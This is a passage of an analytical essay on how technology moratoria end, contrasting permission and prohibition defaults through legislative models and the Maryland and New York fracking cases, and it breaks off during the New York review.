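# When a technology moratorium's study deadline passes: lapse into permission or continued prohibition

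## How a technology moratorium ends and who has to act

A technology moratorium is a temporary ban on using, selling or developing a technology. Governments have adopted moratoria on fracking, facial recognition, genetically modified crops and driverless vehicles, and since 2025 many American counties and towns have adopted them for data centres. A moratorium usually comes with an order to study the technology, and often with a deadline. Studies run late and legislatures have other business, so the deadline may arrive before anyone has finished the report or decided what to do next. Some laws then make the technology legal, while others keep it banned until somebody lifts the ban. Proposals to pause AI development raise the same question of how the pause would end.

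A moratorium can be written to end without anyone acting. In 2015 Maryland's legislature barred the state's Department of the Environment from issuing permits for fracking until 1 October 2017. Fracking extracts oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure until it cracks. The department had to adopt fracking regulations by 1 October 2016, but they could not take effect until 1 October 2017. The bar would then have ended without a further vote, an official's signature or a report. A permanent ban replaced it in 2017, and the original wording survives in brackets in the act that made the change, the Maryland General Assembly's *Oil and Natural Gas* (2017).

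New York's legislature took a different approach in 2020, when it barred schools from buying or using biometric identifying technology, meaning any tool that helps verify who someone is from a physical trait such as a face, fingerprint or voice. The current wording dates from January 2021, when the New York State Legislature's *Assembly Bill A954* (2021) replaced the original act and moved the ban from the education law to the technology law. Under that wording, now in the New York State Technology Law's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, the ban lasts until 1 July 2022 or until the state's commissioner of education authorises the technology, "whichever occurs later". The commissioner may not authorise it until the director of the state's information technology office has issued a report on twelve listed subjects, including privacy and the risk of false matches for different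 groups of people. The law gives the director no deadline, so if the director had never finished the report, the ban would have continued indefinitely after July 2022 without a vote to extend it.

### Permission defaults and prohibition defaults

The default of a moratorium is the legal position that holds if nobody takes a further decision. Maryland's clause had a permission default, meaning the ban would end on its date unless someone extended it or made it permanent. New York's has a prohibition default, meaning the ban continues until a named body lifts it. New York uses a later-of clause, which ends a ban on a set date or on an official authorisation, whichever comes later. A later-of clause in effect creates a prohibition default, because the date alone can never lift the ban. The study clause is the part of a moratorium that requires a report, usually from a named body and by a named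 date.

Some writers would hesitate to call New York's ban a moratorium. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local American pauses on data centres, solar and wind farms and battery storage, defines a moratorium as a temporary restriction that accompanies active planning and responds to an identified concern. A restriction that lacks one of these features is a permanent ban, an arbitrary freeze or an indefinite delay. A ban that continues by default after its deadline fits this definition poorly, because it can last indefinitely even if it was meant to be temporary. A wider definition is more useful for comparing how moratoriums end, because it covers both those that lapse into permission and those that continue as prohibitions.

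*Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) defines a sunset clause as one under which a law expires either automatically or subject to a legislature's positive or negative authorisation. Its main examples are anti-terrorism and pandemic laws, where the expiring provisions give the state powers, so the expiry date protects citizens against the government. A moratorium restricts people who want to use a technology, so its expiry date protects them, and anyone who fears the technology has reason to want a weaker expiry date.

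### Four parts of an ending

A drafter has to settle the date, the condition for lifting the ban, which body can lift it, and whether that body needs a report before it may decide. Drafters often fail to separate these questions, which makes it hard to tell from the text whether the ban ends or continues by default.

The date in a moratorium may be the day the ban will end, as in Maryland, or only the first day it can end, as in New York. If New York's commissioner had authorised cameras in 2021, schools would still have had to wait until July 2022. Even an expiry date can be unclear. Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001 set some of its powers to end on the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after 31 December 2006. Molloy and colleagues doubt that an ordinary reader could work out that day, and they recommend naming a specific date.

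The condition is an event that has to happen, such as the adoption of new rules. Chatham County in North Carolina paused data centres until 11 February 2027 or until it approves new zoning regulations, whichever comes first. New York's clause also combines a date with an official act. Under an "earlier-of" clause like Chatham's, the moratorium lapses on the date even if officials have not acted, whereas a "later-of" clause would keep the prohibition in place until they do. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Legislative Drafting Manual* (2025) has separate entries for laws that terminate on a date and laws whose termination depends on a contingency, and the Maryland General Assembly's *Abnormal Effective Date List* (2025) uses separate codes for laws of limited duration and laws awaiting a contingency.

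How a moratorium ends also depends on who has to act and whether the ban ends or continues if they do nothing. In Britain, a ministerial order under the negative procedure becomes law after a set period unless one of the Houses of Parliament objects, while under the affirmative procedure both Houses must approve it. The same order would therefore lift a moratorium more easily under the negative procedure. Maryland's ban would have expired on its own, and the legislature had to pass an act to prevent that. In New York only the commissioner can lift the ban, and the commissioner depends on the director's report, so either of them could prolong the ban by doing nothing.

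An order to write a report has no effect on how long a ban lasts unless the drafter connects the two. The Maryland manual advises that a bill which merely requires a report needs no termination clause. In Baltimore County's 2026 pause on data-centre permits, for example, the planning board had to submit a study by 1 October, and the pause could last until the end of the year at the latest (S&P Global, 2026). A late study would not have extended that limit. Similarly, Molloy and colleagues found that the clauses in the Canadian act and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 set out who must approve an extension but do not explicitly require anyone to review how the measures had worked first.

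The combinations that occur in practice look like this:

| How the ban ends | Example | Who must act to lift it | Must a report come first? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a date | Maryland, fracking permits | Nobody | No | Permission |
| By a final date, with a study due before it | Baltimore County, data centres | Nobody | No, though one is due | Permission |
| On a date or on new rules, whichever is earlier | Chatham County, data centres | Nobody; the county can end it sooner | No | Permission |
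| On a date or on authorisation, whichever is later | New York, biometrics in schools | Commissioner of education | Yes | Prohibition |
| No date; ends when a body repeals it or adopts rules | Some local pauses on data centres | The body named, or the one that adopted the ban | Only if the drafter adds it | Prohibition |

A later-of clause does not need a report requirement. If New York's legislature had let the commissioner decide without any evidence, the default would have been the same.

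Bills introduced in the same year on the same technology can end a moratorium in opposite ways. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* lists state bills on large data centres. A South Dakota bill would have stopped new construction until 30 June 2027, and a Vermont bill would order an impact study and bar AI data centres until 2030. By contrast, a South Carolina bill would prohibit local approvals until the legislature adopts a "comprehensive oversight framework", and a Wisconsin bill would prohibit operation until certain conditions exist. The South Carolina and Wisconsin bills therefore default to continued prohibition.

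### When the practical default differs from the legal one

After a moratorium ends, people may still be unable to do what the law now permits, and officials may keep enforcing the ban by delay. This depends partly on whom the moratorium binds. New York's binds schools, so a school can buy a system as soon as the ban lifts. Maryland's bound the agency that issues permits, so its end would have let the agency grant a permit, but a driller would still have had to apply and wait for an answer. If the agency had also failed to write the regulations, the ban would have ended on time without the rules that the legislature wanted in place first.

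An agency can therefore keep a technology out with no ban in force. It can refuse to accept applications, or accept them and never decide. Bommarito calls an indefinite delay in processing applications a de facto moratorium, and notes that it lacks the legal safeguards of one that a legislature has formally adopted. The 2025 pause on data centres in DeKalb County, Georgia, has separate provisions against taking applications and against granting or denying them. Many states also set deadlines for officials to rule on permits. Lordstown, Ohio, suspended those deadlines during its pause, but only 4.3% of the texts Bommarito analysed have such a clause. Without one, officials may have a legal duty to decide while the pause forbids it.

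The opposite problem arises when a ban lapses before new rules replace it. Douglas County and Troup County, also in Georgia, each adopted a 90-day pause on data centres in 2025, and both pauses appear to have expired with no new rules. The old zoning code then applies again, even though it may be what prompted the pause. Some codes allow data centres in industrial zones as of right, so a lapse means full permission in those zones. Where the code does not mention data centres, much depends on how local officials interpret it.

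Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere in the world, made something close to prohibition the default without a moratorium. Its board concluded that state law gave it no authority to impose a blanket moratorium. In March 2025 it changed its zoning so that data centres in key industrial districts, previously allowed as of right, each need a special exception. Developers there now cannot build unless the board approves, and the requirement has no end date.

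Repeated renewal can also keep in force a moratorium that would otherwise lapse into permission. DeKalb's pause began at 100 days in July 2025, and by December the county had extended it twice, to June 2026. Congress wrote 16 sections of the USA Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then reauthorised the act several times. The legal scholar John Finn, whose international study Molloy and colleagues cite, found that anti-terrorism laws of this kind very rarely expire. Renewal can also be quick. A committee of British MPs spent 32 minutes on whether to extend one set of terrorism powers for five more years. The Patriot Act is weak evidence that legislators would renew a moratorium as readily, however, because governments wanted to keep their anti-terrorism powers, whereas companies press for an end to a ban on a profitable technology.

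### The choice of cases

Ideally one would take a large set of moratoria, sort them by default and compare what happened. Nobody appears to have published such a dataset for technology. Bommarito's comes nearest. It covers 222 local pauses in 30 states up to April 2026, and it sorts the wording of 348 texts by how they end:

- 27.6% run for a fixed period.
- 13.5% have an earlier-of clause.
- 12.4% end on a calendar date.
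- 7.8% are open-ended.

These patterns cover about 61% of the texts and do not include later-of clauses. The accompanying *Codebook* reports that about 50 of the pauses had ended. Permanent rules replaced about 27 of them, 18 lapsed with no documented replacement, and local governments repealed five early. Another 11 pauses were running on extensions.

Comparing how the pauses are set to end with their outcomes would show little, because most were still in force and almost all have permission defaults, partly because American land-use law encourages local governments to choose them. California, for instance, caps such a pause at 45 days, with extensions up to two years in total. In 2002 the US Supreme Court upheld about 32 months of building moratoria around Lake Tahoe but advised special scepticism towards any that last more than a year. Bommarito's *Methodology* adds that one pause can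 supply several of the 348 texts, such as an ordinance and the minutes of the meeting that adopted it, and that the data describe what was found online and cannot support causal claims. The project's *Known gaps and limitations* lists federal moratoria as out of scope, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists tracking each pause to its outcome as future work.

Related research only partly covers how technology bans end. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* introduces a dataset of the expiry dates, review provisions and termination requirements of international sanctions, which suggests that a similar dataset could be built for technology bans. An empirical study of temporary laws in Israel's parliament, summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2017), found a large gap between scholars' theories about such laws and how legislators use them, but it covers temporary legislation of every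 kind. Keller and Appelman's *An anatomy of digital technology bans* analyses technology bans as regulatory discourse, meaning the arguments and justifications that surround a ban, and does not cover how bans end.

That leaves case studies, and the newest moratoria are poor candidates because their deadlines are too recent or still ahead. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide pause on very large data centres only on 14 July 2026, for up to a year (Jackson and Bernard 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). Fracking, facial recognition, gene drives and genetically modified crops, and driverless vehicles have longer histories. Each has drawn bans or refusals to open a market, along with demands for study, and in most places enough time has passed to see who acted and who did not. Fracking also allows a comparison between two eastern American states,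 Maryland and New York, that faced the same industry. Few closely matched cases have opposite defaults, so some of the comparisons are looser than ideal, and moratoria that left a long public record may differ from those that ended quietly.

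## What the default should change in theory

A moratorium's default matters because making a new decision is hard, so legislatures may not reach a considered one by the deadline. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default rules, and that passing a law takes so much effort that this one difference has large consequences. Blocking a repeal is almost always easier than passing something new. When the first US Congress debated whether a revenue law should have an expiry date, Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single house could block a later repeal.

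### Veto points

A veto point is a person or body whose agreement is needed before a new decision can take effect. If a decision needs the agreement of three, such as two legislative chambers and a governor, and each independently agrees with probability 0.6, the chance of it passing is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The default stands about 78% of the time, even though each of the three is more likely than not to want a change. A favourable study that lifts each probability to 0.8 raises the chance of passing to about 51%.

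The default can greatly change the outcome when three bodies must all agree to override it. Suppose each independently has a 60% chance of wanting the technology legal, and otherwise wants the ban to continue. If the ban continues by default, the technology becomes legal only if all three agree to lift the ban, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the time. If the ban lapses by default, all three must agree to extend it, which happens only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, of the time, so the technology becomes legal about 94% of the time.

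| Each body's chance of wanting the technology legal | Chance it is legal under a prohibition default | Chance it is legal under a permission default |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, after a study that finds serious harm | 1% | 49% |
| 60%, with no study or a vague one | 22% | 94% |
| 80%, after a reassuring study | 51% | 99% |

A clear study changes the odds a good deal, but the default still matters. If the default is permission, the technology still ends up legal about half the time after an alarming study, and if the default is prohibition, it stays banned about half the time after a reassuring one.

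These probabilities are invented, and the method is disputed. It resembles the Pressman–Wildavsky model of how governments carry out programmes, in which so many approvals are needed that the success of any federal programme looks like a paradox. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that this result depends on the model's assumptions, that the model's probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case. The weakest assumption here is that the three bodies decide independently. If one party controls all three, they will tend to agree, and the chance of passage rises from 22% towards 60%.

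Repeated attempts to overturn a default also weaken it. Three independent attempts with a 22% chance each have about a 52% chance of at least one success. This helps industry more than its opponents. Under a prohibition default, firms can back a new bill every session for as long as the ban lasts. Under a permission default, opponents have until the expiry date to extend the ban, and after that they have to ban something firms may already have invested in.

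### The reversion point

A legislator's willingness to support a bill depends on what will happen if it fails. In *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, Jason Oh (2015) argues that the renewal of an expiring law depends on whether a few key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply without it. If a moratorium would lapse into permission, that policy is the old law that allowed the technology. Legislators who find the old law intolerable have reason to extend even a ban they dislike.

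Economists use the term "reversion point" for the outcome that follows if a proposal fails. The term appears in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979). *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) sets out the standard model, in which an official who wants the largest possible budget makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they refuse, spending reverts to an amount already fixed by law. Voters accept any offer that is at least as good for them as that amount.

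Suppose a deciding voter wants to spend 50 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is 40, the voter will accept anything up to 60, because both are 10 away from 50. If the fallback is 10, the voter will accept anything up to 90. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more spending the official can get approved. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive new bridge when the old one is in worse condition, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size of the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one.

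The same reasoning applies to a ban. Let 0 stand for a complete ban and 100 for unrestricted use, and suppose the deciding legislator wants 30, perhaps a few closely monitored sites. Under a prohibition default, the reversion point is 0. A committee chair who favours the industry can propose 60, which is as close to 30 as the ban is. Under a permission default, the reversion point is 100, and a chair who opposes the technology can get a permanent ban, because 0 is much closer to 30 than 100 is. A chair who already likes the reversion point proposes nothing. The legislator does not get 30 in any of these cases.

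A default can therefore help the side it appears to hurt, provided that side writes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal saw the same danger in laws that end government programmes unless Congress renews them. If a majority would never let a programme end, a default budget of zero strengthens the agency that proposes the next budget. A milder default weakens the proposer. If the ban automatically gave way to limited trials, at 20 on the scale, the industry's ally could get no more than 40.

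The model has one proposer and a single vote, and everyone knows what everyone else wants. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) lets the proposer make a series of offers, each adapted to the result of the last vote. If policies can vary in enough ways, the proposer then gets their favourite outcome whatever the initial default was. A chair's ability to keep bringing bills back may therefore matter more than the wording of the moratorium.

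Legislators in the 1978 model also understand what they are voting on, which is a strong assumption for a new technology. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study an approver who may be unable to judge the proposal. In their example, a policy worth *x* to the proposer is worth 2 − *x* to the approver, and the average *x* is 1, so a randomly chosen policy would benefit both on average. But the proposer chooses the policy, so an approver who can never judge it should assume it is the proposer's favourite. With three feasible policies, the highest *x* averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, and the approver still expects to gain. With four, it averages about 2.08, so the approver expects to lose and should refuse.

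When there is some chance that the approver can judge the proposal, the proposer makes better offers, but the approver still distrusts them. With eight feasible policies and a one-in-four chance of an informed approver, the proposer offers something good for both sides 84% of the time, yet the approver accepts only 34% of offers. A credible study makes it more likely that legislators can tell a good proposal from a bad one, so it can make the default easier to replace even when the industry already knows the findings.

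### Who pays for evidence

Suppose access to a market is worth $100 million, the ban continues by default, and a study costs $5 million. As above, a study that is certain to be favourable raises the chance of lifting the ban from 22% to 51%. A firm that would have the whole market to itself gains about $30 million in expected value from the study, so it pays for it.

Now suppose ten equal rivals would share the market. Each gains about 3 million from the study, less than it costs, so none pays for it alone. With these figures, a firm will pay alone only if there are five or fewer firms. The ten could split the cost at half a million each and all gain, but each would gain more if the other nine paid. Unless a trade association or a regulator can make them contribute, the study may never happen, even though it is worth six times its cost to the industry.

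*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) reaches a related result for benefits that go to the public, using a model of a firm that tests a product before asking permission to sell it. The firm tests too little when others receive a large enough share of a good product's benefits. It tests too much when it captures all of them, because it does not bear the losses from a bad product. The model has no rival firms, but benefits also go elsewhere when a competitor uses someone else's study to enter the market.

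Real studies can also hurt the firm that pays for them. In the example, a study that finds harm cuts the chance of lifting the ban from 22% to 1%, a loss of about 21 million. If the results will be public, the single firm should pay only if it thinks a favourable result is at least 51% likely. If it could hide a bad result undetected, a 17% chance would be enough. This is a reason to require publication, but firms may then commission fewer studies.

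A permission default nearly removes the firm's motive to pay for a study. The same three bodies would leave the technology legal 94% of the time without one. A reassuring study would add less than 6 million to the firm's expected value, while an alarming one would subtract about 45 million. The firm would need to be about 99% sure of a reassuring result before paying for the study.

Under a permission default, opponents have the most to gain from evidence, but they are often less able to pay for it. Suppose a ban is worth 10,000 dollars to each of 10,000 households near the proposed sites, or 100 million dollars in total. A study that finds harm is worth about 4,500 dollars to each household, and no household will pay 5 million dollars for it. The study therefore usually depends on public money or on a campaign group that can raise funds.

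### Who gains from delay

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a firm that pays for tests, publishes the results, and needs a regulator's approval to sell its product. The firm earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains if a good product reaches the market, loses if a bad one does, and pays nothing for the tests. Both revise a shared estimate of the probability that the product is good. The firm gives up if the estimate falls too low, and the regulator approves if it rises high enough.

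Suppose a good product is worth 1 to the regulator and a bad one −3. If the regulator had to decide at once, it would approve any product it thought more than 75% likely to be good. But if it can ask for more tests at the firm's expense, it will require a higher probability. Approval then costs the firm more, so the firm abandons the product sooner after disappointing results, and some good products never reach the market. Henry and Ottaviani show that both the firm and the regulator do better if the regulator commits in advance to a more lenient standard than it would otherwise set.

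If a ban continues by default and an official may lift it but never has to, the official is like a regulator who has made no commitment. Firms have a reason to hurry, but if the official can always ask for another report, they also have a reason to give up. By this reasoning, a clause that names the findings that would end the ban should produce more research than one that leaves the decision to the official.

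Several assumptions in the model fit a moratorium badly. The model has one firm, which always gains from approval, whereas a moratorium may affect many firms, including incumbents that already earn money from the technology in that place. If the moratorium exempts existing operations, incumbents gain from every month that it keeps entrants out. The model also makes approval irreversible, gives both sides a payoff of zero from rejection, and assumes that both sides lose from delay because they value the future less than the present. But an official who fears blame for an accident may be comfortable with delay, and residents who wanted the ban gain from each extra year of it. Stalling should therefore be more common under a real prohibition default than the model implies.

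The model does not cover a permission default, because the firm reaches the market by waiting. If a late report cannot move the expiry date, a slow study helps industry and hurts opponents. A vague study has much the same effect, because it leaves the three bodies in the middle row of the table, where the technology is legal 94% of the time. Under a prohibition default, the technology is legal 22% of the time in that row, so a vague study helps opponents.

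Waiting does not always produce a better study. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse activities for which some evidence appears only after a firm has started, when undoing the activity is costly. A prohibition default may block the evidence that officials say they need, unless the law allows trials or officials can learn from other places. A permission default lets the evidence accumulate, but only after firms have built wells or sold products. In the model by Henry and colleagues, an unregulated firm enters the market at once and never withdraws.

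### Whom the deadline hurries

The most direct prediction is that the default puts time pressure on the side it disfavors. If the moratorium lapses into permission, opponents need a finished study and agreement from three bodies before the deadline, while firms only have to wait. If the prohibition continues, opponents can wait while firms lose money each month.

The length of the moratorium should affect how strong this pressure is. Gersen argues that people rarely spend much effort on repealing a law that will soon expire, but treat one with a distant expiry date as permanent. Under a two-year moratorium that lapses into permission, firms would have little reason to seek an early repeal, and opponents would do most of their work near the end. Under a ten-year one, both sides would at first treat the ban as permanent. A near expiry date can also attract lobbying because legislators can use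 the threat of expiry to extract favours.

Scholars disagree about whether the pressure improves the evidence. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding partly because it would force Congress to deliberate again. Gersen similarly argues that deciding in stages lets legislators use information they lacked the first time. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis on expiring laws, includes a model in which the need for renewal induces lobbies to reveal what they know. Kysar (2011), however, argues that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

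Sunset clauses for American state agencies and rules give the sceptics some support. Baugus and Bose, in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, found that in several states most of the agencies and laws under review continued, though often with changes. This counts against a simple reading of the veto-point calculation, because legislators regularly overrode a legal default of expiry. But the agencies and laws they renewed, like the Patriot Act, had backers that a ban may lack. The Archbridge Institute, summarising a study of about 60 years of state data, concludes that expiry dates work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal requires an active choice.

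The prediction about hurry could still fail, because a party's hurry matters only if it can influence the study. Firms can speed up a report if they fund it or hold the data, and opponents can if they have seats on the commission that writes it. If a state agency writes the report alone, neither side may be able to speed it up, unless the law includes a statutory hammer, a harsh rule that takes effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline. A side that cannot influence the study would do better to bypass it. Opponents facing a permission default would seek an extension or a permanent ban without waiting for the report, and firms facing a prohibition default would lobby to repeal the moratorium or transfer the decision to a friendlier decision-maker.

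The two accounts predict different things. If one side's urgency speeds up the study, reports should arrive sooner when that side pays for them or supplies the data. If it does not, reports should run equally late under both defaults, and the default should mainly affect who lobbies and what they ask for.

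## Fracking in Maryland and New York

Maryland and New York both lie partly over the Marcellus Shale, the gas-bearing rock that was the source of drilling booms in Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Both states blocked fracking while officials studied it and later banned it, but their temporary prohibitions had opposite defaults. New York could not issue permits for large-scale fracking until it finished an environmental review, so its prohibition would last as long as the review did. Maryland's legislature set its prohibition to lapse on 1 October 2017.

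To frack a shale well, a company drills down to the shale, drills sideways for a mile or more, and pumps in millions of gallons of water, sand and chemicals to crack the rock. The sand holds the cracks open so that gas can flow up the well.

### Maryland's study

Companies began leasing land in Garrett and Allegany counties, in the far west of Maryland, around 2006. By 2011 some had applied for permits to frack, but the state had issued none. In June 2011 Governor Martin O'Malley, a Democrat, ordered the state's environment and natural resources departments to study "whether and how" companies could produce gas without unacceptable risks (State of Maryland, *2011 Executive Orders*, 2011). The departments had to consult an advisory commission, whose members included local officials, a resident of the region, and representatives of a gas company and an environmental group.

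The order does not ban permits. The state declined to issue any until the final report was out, the Associated Press reported in CBS News' *Md. Budget Plan Includes Money For Fracking Study*, and Heather Mizeur, a Democratic delegate, planned a bill to make that policy law. Maryland therefore prohibited fracking in practice during the study, but only through the governor's policy, which a new governor could drop.

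The departments met only the first of the order's three deadlines, delivering a report on taxes and liability in December 2011. Their report on best practices for drilling was due in August 2012 but appeared in July 2014, after a University of Maryland team had surveyed other states' practices and the public had sent in more than 4,000 comments on a draft. The final report was due in August 2014 but appeared on 19 December.

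In January 2013 Maggie McIntosh, chair of the House environment committee, said that a lack of resources had hampered the study, according to Capital News Service's *Fracking best practices, studies changing in Maryland* (2013). That week O'Malley proposed $1.5 million for it. The departments' first report had recommended a fee on gas leases to fund the research, but the state paid for all five studies done by outside contractors. Companies had some reason to pay, since they had leased more than 100,000 acres and could not drill until the study ended. Each would have benefited even if others paid, which would explain why none did so voluntarily, though they may also have doubted that Maryland's gas was worth the trouble.

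The final report, the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Marcellus Shale Safe Drilling Initiative Study* (2014), includes Towson University researchers' estimates of the economic effects if companies extracted none, a quarter or three quarters of the gas. At the highest rate, they estimated that Garrett County, with about 30,000 people, would gain up to 2,425 jobs in the peak year. But the departments expected most of the economic benefit to last only a few years, and they warned that drilling could hurt tourism and property values around Deep Creek Lake, which supply much of the county's revenue.

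The governor's order listed 17 specific subjects to study, including groundwater, road damage and insurance, but not the health of people living near wells. The commission had no public health representative until 2013. A University of Maryland team delivered a health study in July 2014, without having had the chance to survey residents' health before any drilling began. The team predicted that an influx of gas workers would strain local health care, but Garrett County's health officer disagreed, and the departments sided with the officer.

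The departments concluded that the risks could be "managed to an acceptable level" if companies followed every recommended practice and the state enforced the rules rigorously. They admitted that nobody had tested some of the practices. They also noted that peer-reviewed work on contamination and health had begun to appear only three or four years earlier, and that nobody knew for certain what kind of gas lay under Maryland. They proposed to monitor the first wells closely and tighten the rules as knowledge improved.

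O'Malley's administration published draft rules on 9 January 2015, shortly before leaving office. His Republican successor, Larry Hogan, had called fracking "an economic gold mine" during the campaign. With the study finished and Hogan in office, opponents could no longer rely on the state to withhold permits.

### The 2015 law

The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 449* (2015), which became the state's moratorium, originally would have barred fracking permits until 30 April 2023 or until a panel of ten experts had reported on whether the state should issue them, whichever came later. The ban would therefore have continued indefinitely if legislative leaders had never appointed the panel. At least five panel members had to be public health experts, and nobody who worked for the state or for a gas driller could serve. The House of Delegates shortened the ban to April 2018 but kept the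 panel, and passed the bill by 93 votes to 45.

The Senate removed the panel and moved the ban's end date forward to 1 October 2017. Its version required fracking rules by 1 October 2016 instead of a new study. Senators passed this version by 45 to 2, and the House accepted it by 103 to 33, according to the bill's official history, the Maryland General Assembly's *Environment* (2015). Allowing fracking by default after the ban probably made the bill easier to support, although the shorter ban may have mattered as much. Environmental advocates preferred the House version, according to a newspaper summary in SEJ's *Maryland Senate Passes Two-Year Fracking Moratorium*.

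Hogan neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and it became law on 30 May 2015. In Inside Climate News' *Free of Fanfare, Maryland Adopts Fracking Moratorium*, Mitch Jones of the campaign group Food & Water Watch credited small business owners in western Maryland, who had flooded legislators' offices with calls and letters.

Shale drilling would not have begun in Maryland as soon as the moratorium ended. The state's gas rules, which dated from 1993, generally prohibited a new gas well within 2,000 feet of another in the same reservoir. Shale companies usually drill several wells from one site, so they needed new rules to operate as they normally do. O'Malley's departments had also recommended two years of water monitoring before any drilling. In its *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2015), the Maryland Department of Legislative Services considered high-volume fracking unlikely to begin before the state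 updated its rules, and reported that no company had a fracking application pending.

### The draft rules

In June 2016, Hogan's administration published papers proposing significant changes to O'Malley's draft. The changes would let companies drill closer to homes and do less environmental testing, but would require more layers of casing around each well and keep drilling away from three reservoirs. The administration then missed the deadline of 1 October 2016.

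Reactions to the delay, reported in a Baltimore Sun story carried by Oil & Gas 360's *Maryland's Push for a Permanent Frac Ban Begins*, fit what one would expect under a default of permission. People who favoured fracking were relaxed. George Edwards, a Republican senator from western Maryland, said the more time officials spent on the rules, the better. Drew Cobbs, head of the Maryland Petroleum Council, an industry group, thought the timing made no difference as long as the rules came out before the legislature met in January. Kumar Barve, chair of the House committee in charge of energy, insisted that the deadline was mandatory, because legislators wanted time to judge the rules before the ban ended. Josh Tulkin of the Sierra Club asked how a department that could not write rules on time would enforce them.

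Some opponents had little interest in better rules. Bobby Zirkin, a Democratic senator who was preparing a bill for a permanent ban, said the department could "hold off on the regulations forever". Engage Mountain Maryland, a group from western Maryland, told officials that fracking would seriously harm the region even under stronger rules. But David Vanko, a geologist and university dean who had chaired O'Malley's commission, called the 2015 draft a good proposal that depended on solid enforcement and monitoring, and warned that Hogan's changes could make the risks "too great to accept".

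The department eventually published formal draft rules, which Engage Mountain Maryland said largely copied O'Malley's, and public comments closed on 14 December 2016. It could have adopted the rules on 30 December, but the day before, a joint committee of legislators asked it to wait so that they could study them and the comments, according to *Legislative Committee Puts Hold On Fracking Regulations*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News. The request pushed adoption into the 2017 session, when legislators expected to vote on a ban. It also left Maryland without new rules nine months before the moratorium was due to end, although the study was finished.

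### The campaign and the 2017 ban

Opponents first introduced a bill to ban fracking in 2013, before there was an expiry date. Quaker Earthcare Witness' *Friends Help Ban Fracking in Maryland* reports that the bill won two votes in committee and died there, as did a second bill in 2014. Supporters of the campaign remembered the October 2017 expiry date as the sign that "the time to do something had arrived".

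In the Sierra Club's *Maryland bans fracking*, Food & Water Watch describes the two-year moratorium as time to organise. The Don't Frack Maryland coalition grew to more than 170 organisations between 2015 and 2017, and campaigners won bans in Prince George's County, Anne Arundel County, Baltimore City and the small western town of Friendsville. Food & Water Watch employed five field organisers during the 2017 session. Campaigners delivered 35,000 petitions and letters, generated more than 5,500 calls to Senate offices and brought more than a thousand marchers to Annapolis, the state capital. Police arrested thirteen protesters. These figures are a campaign group's account of its own success, but they describe an effort concentrated on the last session before the deadline.

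The Maryland General Assembly had another option in *Senate Bill 862* (2017), which would have extended the moratorium to October 2019, ordered a new study by July 2018 and required stricter rules after the study. The bill would also have held a referendum in every local jurisdiction in 2018. Where voters rejected fracking, it would have stayed illegal until they approved it in a later referendum, so the bill combined a statewide default of permission with a default of prohibition in each place that voted no. Its 24 sponsors, a bare majority of the 47-member Senate, included Edwards, who supported fracking, and the Senate president, Mike Miller, who said he had always opposed it but wanted residents of the western counties to have a voice.

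The House passed the permanent ban by 97 to 40 on 10 March, and Hogan endorsed it a week later. According to WTOP's *Md. Gov. Hogan supports permanent fracking ban* (2017), he explained that his administration had proposed rules so strict that they would have made fracking "virtually impossible", but the legislature had not enacted them. He accused Miller and others of planning to "open the door for fracking", and so decided to move from virtually banning it to actually banning it.

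This resembles the reversion-point argument. By Governor Hogan's account, he wanted something close to a ban, and once the legislators' committee had held up the rules, a full ban was closer to that than letting the moratorium lapse or leaving the question to local referendums. His explanation of his own reversal deserves some suspicion, however, because the House had just voted for the ban by more than two to one and a veto might well have failed.

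The Senate passed the ban by 35 to 10 on 27 March, and Hogan signed it on 4 April. The Maryland General Assembly also repealed the moratorium and the order to write rules. The moratorium had stopped the department from issuing permits for natural gas, but the new law banned fracking for both gas and oil in the state from 1 October 2017, when permits would have become available.

In Inside Climate News' *Fracking Ban About to Become Law in Maryland*, Cobbs called the ban mostly symbolic because companies could have developed only a small part of western Maryland, 100,000 acres. The leases on that land had already expired.

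### New York's review

New York's ban grew out of an environmental review. From 2008 the state's Department of Environmental Conservation held back permits for high-volume fracking while it prepared an environmental impact statement covering all such wells in the state. State law required the commissioner to complete the statement and then issue findings, a formal decision on whether the fracking could go ahead. The process set no date on which permits would become available if the work was late.

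In 2012 the environmental commissioner, Joe Martens, asked the state's health commissioner to review the department's draft, and the review took about two years. According to the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *New York State Department of Health Completes Review of High-volume Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014), health officials read the scientific literature, consulted outside experts and spoke to authorities in nearly every state where companies were fracking.

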